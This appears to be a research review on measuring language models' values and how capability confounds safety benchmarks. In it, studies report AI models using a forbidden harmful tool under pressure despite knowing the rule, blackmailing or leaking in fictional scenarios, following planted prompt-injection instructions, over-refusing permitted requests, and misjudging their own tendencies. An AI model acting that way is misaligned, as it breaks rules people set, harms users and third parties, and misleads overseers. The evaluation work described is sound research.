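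It is unclear which way forcing a model to choose distorts its answers. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which models' forced choices looked almost random after correction for order and label biases, another in which cultural effects grew stronger without forced choices, and a third in which forced and unforced answers were fairly consistent with each other.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulated a chooser who is sometimes torn or indifferent but has to pick anyway. The errors in the priorities inferred from those choices depended on how the chooser broke ties. Flipping a coin added noise, while following the most important consideration made the largest priorities look too large. The inferred priorities still led to good choices on average. Forced answers may therefore predict a model's decisions reasonably well but still give misleading value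 weights, which are what the profile reports.

### Several ways to decline

Coding refusals as yes or no also discards information. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 requests that conflicted mildly with commonly trained values. One asked for an excessively cheerful and playful message to comfort a friend whose father had just died. The models labeled one another's answers without knowing which model had written them, and each answer received its most common label.

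| Model (100 requests each) | Full compliance | Compliance with disavowal | Partial compliance | Refusal with an alternative | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26 | 13 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 17 | 1 | 41 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 11 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 30 | 1 | 12 | 11 |

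An evaluator who counted only flat refusals would conclude that only Llama refused. Counting both kinds of refusal would give Gemini and Llama the same rate, 23%, although Llama disavowed the content nearly three times as often when it complied. Without the instruction about tone, Opus 4.7 asked for clarification or otherwise failed to give a clear response on 60 of the requests, and those responses would fit neither code.

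Jalal-Kamali derived the labels from a sample of these models' answers, so other models may decline in ways the list doesn't cover. But the judges agreed closely on these requests (Fleiss' kappa of 0.89). The distinctions also matter for inferring values, because a model that offers a gentle condolence note instead of a cheerful one shows what it favors and not only what it won't write, as a flat refusal would.

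### A value or a policy

A refusal may reflect a value such as harm avoidance. Or it may result from a policy of refusing certain topics, which a developer could have adopted to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity. In that case, the refusal would be weak evidence of how the model weighs harm.

*Blind Refusal*, by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), offers evidence for both readings. They tested 18 model configurations on requests for help with breaking rules. Most of the rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or had a justified exception, and the rest were sound. The models helped with 24.6% of requests to break the indefensible rules and 4.2% of requests to break the sound ones. If only the mention of rule-breaking triggered refusals, these rates should be about equal. The gap was also wider when the answer required no dangerous knowledge (33 percentage points, versus 9 when it did), as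 expected if the models were responding to potential harm.

The models still declined about three-quarters of the requests concerning indefensible rules, and in more than half of those refusals they discussed the reasons against the rule. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' capacity for moral reasoning. This is plausible, though human reviewers found that the judge credited models with such discussion too often. A model might also refuse out of caution because it can't check the user's story. Pattison and colleagues cite work by Zhao and others, which found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, a refusal need not mean that the model has assessed the request as harmful.

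Timoneda's results fit a topic-triggered policy better than a general concern about harm. Gemma refused all 900 times on abortion but readily adopted users' views about pineapple on pizza. He also cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. A general concern about harm seems unlikely to produce that difference unless the same answer is much more dangerous in Russian.

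An evaluator can vary the harm and the topic separately to test whether refusals express harm avoidance or a policy triggered by topic. If they express harm avoidance, they should become more common as the stakes rise within one topic, and less common when a sensitive word appears in a harmless request. The model should also try to limit harm when it can't refuse, for example when it must choose between two investments that differ in how much a third party could lose. If it refuses to discuss investing $20 as readily as investing a user's life savings, and then ignores the third party's losses, a topic-triggered policy is the better explanation. Asking the model how guarded it is can't replace this test, because its answer may not match its behavior.

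## Is the profile capability in disguise?

Raising the stakes tests a model's values only if the model can tell that the stakes have risen. Suppose a user asks about putting money into a restaurant. If the model doesn't work out that this would take the last of her savings, it will give her the same advice however large the amount, and an evaluator may mistake this for indifference to risk.

Capability can also affect a value score when the model understands the situation. A strong model may recognize which answer the test's author approves of and give it, even if it would act differently elsewhere. An LLM judge may also credit a strong model with better values when its answers are only better written. These problems need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, simplifying a dilemma helps a weak model understand it but also makes the approved answer easier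 to spot.

### Failing, knowing and writing well

A model can score well on a safety benchmark because it lacks ability. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, gives agents a higher safety score the less of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safe, as does one that refuses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, and Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89). But it scored only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, at telling safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones, and in another test it gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items. Its high AgentHarm score may therefore be partly due to incompetence, but the score doesn't show how much.

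Knowing the right answer is also different from acting on it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores a model's honesty separately from its factual accuracy. Across 27 models, it reports that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to know more but be less honest under pressure. Ranking these models by whether they could identify the true statement would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by whether they would say it.

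The evidence on judges comes from *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a benchmark of how well models adapt their style to a user. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, answered 100 prompts without any information about the user. A judge then rated how personalized the answers were, using three versions of the question. Neither model could have personalized its answers, but the small one scored 16% to 30% lower than the large one.

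The judge also gave higher scores to writing that only appeared personalized. The researchers told the large model to write as if it knew the user well, but still gave it no information about the user. One of its personalization ratings rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, while its overall quality rating fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so better writing can't explain the increase.

As a remedy, Spohn and colleagues have the judge rate narrow stylistic traits, such as persuasiveness. They then reverse a random half of the ratings by replacing each score s with 11 − s, which cancels out any general bias in the judge's ratings. All the versions scored between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5.

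An evaluator of values can't copy this directly, because random reversal would also cancel a real value. A consistently cautious model would end up at 5.5 too. But an evaluator can use another idea from Spohn and colleagues, who chose their judge partly by checking that its ratings for following a principle and for avoiding it added up to about 11. Suppose a judge gives a well-written answer 8 for caution and 5 for boldness, and a clumsy answer 6 for caution and 3 for boldness. Subtracting each boldness rating from 11 and averaging the result with the caution rating gives (8 + 6)/2 = 7 for the first answer and (6 + 8)/2 = 7 for the second. The two answers are equally cautious, and the judge gave the better-written one higher ratings on both scales.

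### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They applied principal component analysis to 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

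Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 0.79 (MT-Bench) and 0.62 (Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers). The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was hardly distinguishable from another capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that one of these was TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful behavior in text adventure games, had a negative correlation.

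Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their results justify suspicion of a safety score that rises with every larger model, but a high correlation with capability can have other explanations. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, in which case even a perfect safety benchmark would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

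### An audit of agent benchmarks

Wang and colleagues extended this work in July 2026 to models acting as agents. They ran four safety benchmarks, R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so most of the analysis concerns the other three benchmarks. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardized scores on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

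R-Judge's headline metric turned out to reward a program with neither values nor ability. The metric, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that a model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct). Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the benchmark, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

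Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognized 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702.

Scoring the same answers in other ways changed how strongly R-Judge correlated with capability. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a rank correlation of +0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the success rate on safe records alone, had a correlation of only +0.16. But a program that always answered "safe" would have perfect specificity, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Specificity's weak correlation with MMLU could partly reflect response bias, meaning differences in how readily models say "unsafe", so it doesn't by itself make specificity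 the better choice for an evaluator who wants a measure free of capability.

Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success on customer service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The table gives rank correlations across 19 to 21 models. The first row is for capability itself, and the other rows are partial correlations that adjust for capability.

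| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is good evidence that AgentHarm measures something besides the kind of knowledge MMLU tests, though its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Because both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, the correlation doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. AgentHarm also correlated only weakly with avoiding blackmail and leaks (+0.13).

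The correlation of −0.44 in the first row means that the more capable models blackmailed or leaked more often, which would be alarming if it held generally. But when Wang and colleagues expanded the panel from 21 to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the 19 new models alone it was +0.07. The shrinkage is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. It is still unclear whether capability makes this behavior more or less likely.

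### A choice between two tools

A test can reduce the role of capability by making the good and the bad option equally easy. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) applies this idea in 5,874 simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. In each task, an agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. The agent is told that both tools achieve the goal and what harm the forbidden one would cause. The safe tool then fails every time with an error the agent can't fix, while the agent receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages pressing it to finish. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent uses the forbidden tool.

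The 12 models averaged 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ignorance of the rules can't explain these rates, because when asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed. All of them would have scored almost perfectly on a questionnaire about following safety rules.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that propensity is largely decoupled from general capability, because safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With only 12 models, its rough 95% interval runs from −0.50 to +0.64, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. LMArena is also a doubtful proxy for capability. Ren and colleagues used the same ratings to measure alignment with human preferences and found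 a correlation of 0.62 with their capability score, so the ratings partly reflect other qualities people like in an answer. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence that propensity and capability are separate, because both models were among the most capable of their time.

However, the forbidden tool was easier to use because it needed no inputs, whereas an agent often had to gather information before calling the safe one. A weak model might choose the forbidden tool for that reason. This could partly explain why Qwen 3 8B used it in 57.8% of tasks even without pressure. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37.1%, and the safe tool was probably not too difficult for that model.

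The names of the tools mattered too. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% and o3's from 10.5% to 40.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 79.0% to 84.3%, so the gap between o3 and Gemini narrowed from 68.5 points to 44. Much of the apparently greater concern about harm was sensitivity to a suspicious name, but a large difference remained.

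These results are compatible with safety benchmarks that closely track capability, because the benchmarks test different things. R-Judge scores a model on noticing danger, which takes skill. In PropensityBench, the instructions point out the danger, so the score depends mostly on how the model responds. The MASK results follow the same pattern, with knowledge rising and honesty falling as compute grows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partially correlated, and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability more than capability gains would predict. Evaluators should therefore expect a value score to track capability more closely when the model has to discover for itself what is at stake.

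### A success curve with two sides

Another approach is to build the difference between capabilities and propensities into the statistical model. Item response theory usually describes success on a task with an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and the chance of success always rises with ability.

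Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace the single difficulty with an ideal band that runs from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. If θ is now a propensity,

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The first curve lowers the chance of success when a model has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. The constant A raises the peak to 1. The researchers also make the curves steeper for narrow bands, so that success stays near 50% at the limits.

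In the gambling example near the start, where the best choice is a 50% chance of $30, the ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a starting steepness of 1, a model at −1, the middle of the band, always succeeds. A model at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and a very risk-averse model at 3 succeeds only about 4% of the time because it keeps taking the certain $10. If the band's upper limit, u, is infinite, no level of the trait is too high, so the second curve equals 1 everywhere and the equation becomes the ordinary one for capability.

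Each item has an ideal band, the range of a propensity such as caution in which a model is likely to succeed. These bands help to separate propensity from capability because the two produce different patterns of failure. A model that can't do the arithmetic should fail on items with many different bands, while a timid model should succeed when caution is the best policy and fail when it isn't. To estimate a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark each item's ideal band, then found the propensity value, θ, that best explained the model's successes and failures.

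They also kept the questions easy, so that lack of ability would rarely cause a failure. Each propensity had about 250 multiple-choice questions with three options. Two options appealed to models biased in opposite directions, and the third was clearly worse or irrelevant, so a model that guessed would score lower. In a test of color preference, for example, a model chooses between pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

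Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push 12 models toward either extreme of a propensity. The estimated propensity usually moved with the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. One exception was Llama 3.2, which stayed on the prudent side of a scale for answering beyond one's knowledge even when told to overclaim. Even with easy items, the researchers can't say whether it resisted the instruction or lacked the ability to follow it.

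They then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. For each model, they trained a program to predict which questions the model would answer correctly, first using 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, then adding ratings of the propensities it demands. Across six existing benchmarks, adding the propensity ratings improved predictions for a benchmark left out of training by an average of 0.019 in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

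The gain on unseen benchmarks is small but encouraging, because a pattern specific to one benchmark would not carry over to another. But it is indirect evidence about the models' propensities, because the program received ratings of the questions, and these could help by capturing some other feature that makes a question difficult.

The method also requires tasks with a right answer, such as gambles with known payoffs, where too much risk aversion loses money. It doesn't apply directly to dilemmas between two defensible actions, such as those in GYROval, because neither action counts as a success to model. To use it for values, an evaluator would have to build tasks in which favoring honesty, for example, is clearly the best policy in some cases and clearly excessive in others.

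### When training damages the model

Capability is also a confound when researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to misbehave on unrelated prompts. The same fine-tuning can make the model less competent, and its confused answers may be mistaken for malicious ones.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of misbehavior before and after. They scored each change as the increase in the rate of misbehavior divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. They also tested each model on science questions, mathematics and instruction following. If the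 average of these three scores falls by more than five percentage points while misbehavior rises, the benchmark flags the result as potentially confounded.

| Model | Average shift in misbehavior | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |

Ministral had both the largest shift in behavior and the largest loss of capability, so part of its shift may reflect that loss rather than a change in what it favors. But the two Gemma models shifted by almost the same amount even though only the smaller one became less capable, which suggests that capability loss isn't the main cause in general.

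A judge detects hallucination by comparing an answer with a known fact, so a model that has lost the fact will score worse even if its dispositions haven't changed. Dangerous content is harder to explain by lost knowledge. Ministral's shift was 0.73 for hallucination but also 0.64 for dangerous content, which suggests that lost knowledge was at most part of the cause.

A flag of this kind is a warning and doesn't correct the score. The benchmark can also miss a relevant loss because it averages three tests. If a model lost 12 points on the instruction-following test and none on the other two, the average would fall by only 4 points, too little to raise a flag. Domingues and colleagues also exclude incoherent answers, but this leaves fewer and possibly unrepresentative answers for the models whose coherence dropped most. For Ministral, the share of coherent answers fell by 23 points.

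### Easy items, matched models and adjustment

Easy items are the best protection against mistaking a model's failure to understand a question for a value. Their main weakness is that a capable model can more easily infer which answer the evaluator hopes for. PropensityBench suggests that giving each option a drawback helps, since the models it tested identified the rule almost perfectly but often broke it when obeying meant leaving the task undone. Easy items are also weak evidence of how a model behaves in hard cases, where it may have to detect a risk that nobody has mentioned.

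Matching models on capability avoids the need for easy items, but only if the evaluator matches them on the right capability. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.3 70B have almost identical GPQA scores (50.3% and 50.0%). In the audit by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of InjecAgent's planted instructions when it gave valid output, and Llama resisted 31%. Graduate science knowledge doesn't explain the difference. But GPQA doesn't test whether a model can tell a user's request from a sentence planted in an email, so the difference could still be one of skill.

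Models from different developers also differed in safety after adjusting for capability. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. We would expect this if developers instill different dispositions, but they might also train different skills that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

Partial correlation has the same dependence on the proxy. Suppose true capability correlates at 0.8 with both a safety test and an outcome, and nothing else connects them. The test and the outcome will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the evaluator's proxy correlates at only 0.7 with true capability, it will correlate at 0.56 with each of them, and adjusting for it leaves

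(0.64 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.48

The evaluator would see a substantial link "beyond capability" even though capability explains all of it. As with length, adjusting for capability can also remove part of a real difference in values, for example if developers put more effort into the character of their best models.

Small panels make these problems worse. With 18 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. They had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the larger panel gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Specificity's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models, so an evaluator with only those nine would have dismissed specificity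 as just a measure of capability, but the correlation fell to 0.16 across 20.

Measuring the relevant skill on the same items is a better control than a general knowledge test. In the restaurant case, the evaluator could ask each model in a separate chat how many months the user could live on her remaining savings. If both models correctly answer that she would have nothing left, but only one advises her to wait, the difference is unlikely to come from a failure to see the risk. The evaluator should report how many items each model fails on this check, because dropping them leaves the easier cases and can distort the profile, just as dropping refusals can.

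## Does the profile predict what the model does?

A value is a disposition that holds across situations, so a profile that captures a model's values should predict its choices in situations that weren't used to build the profile. For example, a caution score that reflects a value should predict whether the model hesitates before an irreversible bank transfer. Prediction is the most important test of a profile because habits and artefacts can produce every other sign of quality. Biased answers can be consistent, a classifier can recognize a model by its punctuation, and a test can work equally well in every language even if it only measures answer length.

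A correct forecast is weaker evidence than a failed one. A wordy model will be wordy on new tasks too, so a profile that captures only style can forecast well. Models also resemble one another. If 95% of them refuse a request, anyone can predict, without looking at a particular model's profile, that it will refuse. To show that it captures values, a profile has to predict how the model will differ from others in choices that the model's style doesn't determine.

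Most of the evidence concerns self-report, meaning a model's answers to questions about itself.

### Questions written for language models

A model's score on a human personality test may fail to match its behavior because psychologists chose the test's traits to describe people. To avoid this problem, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviors known to differ between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed. One forward-keyed item was "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 items were scenarios with four possible replies.

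Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new chat. Contreras then used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together. This produced five factors, based on 100 of the 240 statements:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests
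- boldness: originality, confidence and strong opinions
- verbosity: unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the loadings from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15 (Tucker's coefficient was at least 0.957).

Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on the same five factors. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated all the answers except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across models.

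| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded or bold, so the models differed in ways observers could see. But the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched what people saw. The average relationship between the two was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate average relationship.

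Noisy human ratings would lower these correlations, and each model's score rests on only about 37 ratings. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the noise allows:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of human ratings)

Verbosity is a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated with human ratings at 0.40, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero. The highest observable correlation was about 0.56, because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31 while the self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable. The observed correlation is 71% of that maximum. It doesn't simply reflect length, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

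Noise can't explain the result for guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings of the five factors (0.62). Correcting for noise only moves the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was about two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

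The 20 requests may have given the models few occasions to be guarded. On the four requests written to elicit guardedness, self-report and human ratings correlated at 0.35, though with so few ratings this could be chance. Self-reports should predict other self-reports much more easily than they predict behavior, but ranking the models by their choices in the 60 scenarios gave an order unrelated to their ratings of statements about the same behaviors (an average correlation of −0.07). The survey format is therefore probably part of the problem.

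### When the judges agree with the model

The self-reports predicted only the LLM judges' ratings of responsiveness. The correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.18 for people's ratings of the same trait. An evaluator who had checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked.

The correlation with the judges rose to 0.67 when Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so it probably does not arise just because models that write long, neatly formatted, enthusiastic answers call themselves responsive and judges reward the same features. After the same adjustment, the correlation with people was 0.30, still indistinguishable from zero. Contreras suggests that training may have given models and judges a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Ordinary length controls would not remove such a bias, and agreement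 among the judges would not reveal it.

With 25 models, this result suggests a bias but doesn't establish one. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a single test with no correction for the four other factors. A simpler explanation, that one underlying quality drives all three measures, is also possible. In that case, self-reports and human ratings should have a correlation of at least about 0.31, the product of the other two correlations (0.53 × 0.59). The observed 0.18 is lower, but the gap could be due to chance. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

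The evidence of length bias is firmer. The judges were supposed to rate unrequested elaboration, but their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count (interval 0.79 to 0.96), compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. These judges would probably penalize a long answer more than people would, even when the question needed one.

### Human questionnaires against everyday answers

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compares models' self-reports with the answers they are likely to give to real users. Eight open-weight models took two questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values and two on the Big Five. To measure behavior, the researchers used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real messages from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had taken the questionnaires and rated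 how closely the responses matched their own thinking. A response counted as expressing a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to rate the response as closer to their own thinking.

Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each response, and ranked the ten values by the average log-probability of the responses that expressed them. The rankings from the two values questionnaires were similar (an average rank correlation of 0.74), but they correlated at only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from response probabilities. For the Big Five, the questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the probabilities.

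Even the weak agreement on values depended on response length. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative, so longer responses tend to score lower. A value can rank high because the responses that express it happen to be short. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token response scores −34.7 and a 100-token response scores −69.3. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both a score of −0.69. When Song and colleagues made this adjustment, the two correlations for values fell from 0.31 and 0.28 to −0.04 and −0.16.

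The gap between questionnaires and behavior therefore survives the adjustment, and is wider for values. But the adjustment also shows that the ranking from probabilities is unstable, so it can't be taken as the models' true order of values. The value that an item was supposed to measure explained about 53% of the variance in a model's questionnaire answers, compared with 23% by chance. It explained only about 4% of the variance in the response probabilities, which is the chance level. People's ratings of the same responses did show some structure (8.4%, compared with 2.3% by chance), so the responses carry information about values. Either the models' values have little effect on which response they favor, or vocabulary and length affect the probabilities enough to hide the effect.

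Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used tasks with more obvious consequences. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations such as care and authority. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and advise on moral dilemmas.

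The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. But the scores had weak or negative correlations with behavior on the matching tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism, but emphasized warmth and generosity in its letters for women. Larger models tended to score lower for racism than smaller models in the same family, but they also tended to show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

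Each questionnaire had only one matching task, and counting stereotyped words in letters measures only a narrow part of sexism, so the negative correlations might not hold with other tasks. Still, the questionnaires may agree only because they share a method. A model that has learned to reject openly prejudiced statements will get low scores on both tests, whatever it does when nobody mentions prejudice.

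### What a model knows about itself

Models might describe their average tendencies inaccurately but still correctly predict which situations will make them behave badly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In the sycophancy test, for example, they had each model predict how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects, then compared the predictions with its behavior.

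| Basis for the forecast | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies. For harmful behavior, models predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for a generic agent. The last row is a useful benchmark for any value profile, because a profile that predicts no better than other models' behavior does has captured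 nothing specific to this model.

However, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that self-reports predict behavior substantially when a model states its intentions and then acts in the same session. The stated intentions are then part of the text the model continues from, so it may just be staying consistent with what it wrote. The paper states that this experiment can't distinguish such consistency from a genuine disposition. Users don't usually begin with a questionnaire, so the separate-session results are the better guide to ordinary use.

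### Situational judgment tests

A situational judgment test describes a realistic problem and asks what to do about it. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a study led by Google Research, turned human questionnaires into tests of this kind. It covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The conversion had four steps:

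1. The researchers collected 260 distinct statements from established questionnaires.
2. They rewrote each statement as a rule for giving advice. A claim to put oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that people should do so. They dropped statements that could not become advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155.
3. Gemini wrote 16 short dilemmas for each rule, each with one action that followed the rule and one that went against it.
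4. Three people checked every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved.

Ten people from a pool of 550, who lived mostly in the United States and Britain, then chose the better action in each dilemma. Twenty-five models answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words, and each answer had to recommend one action in at most two sentences. An LLM judge only had to match each answer to one of the two actions, which leaves less room for its own preferences than rating empathy would. Its verdicts matched the researchers' on all 100 answers they checked.

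In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten people said she should wait, but Grok 4 told her to book. When people were unanimous, the largest models almost always agreed with them. When only about eight in ten people agreed, the largest models matched the majority a little over 80% of the time, and small models did little better than chance.

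Where people were evenly split, a typical model still recommended the same action more than 90% of the time, which suggests that it has definite leanings, at least when the wording is fixed. The models shared many of these leanings, since answers from ten model families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. But Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) report in a Google blog post about the study that average leanings on these dilemmas varied substantially, even among frontier models. A profile needs such differences to predict one model better than another.

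Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models how far they agreed with the 155 rules. Every model placed itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the divided dilemmas. The share of impulsive advice also depends on how tempting the dilemmas are, so a model could be less impulsive than most and still exceed 50% on a set that favors acting fast. The rankings are better evidence of a mismatch, because the models that rated themselves highest on a trait were often not the ones whose advice showed it most. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a rule didn't reliably mean the model followed it more often.

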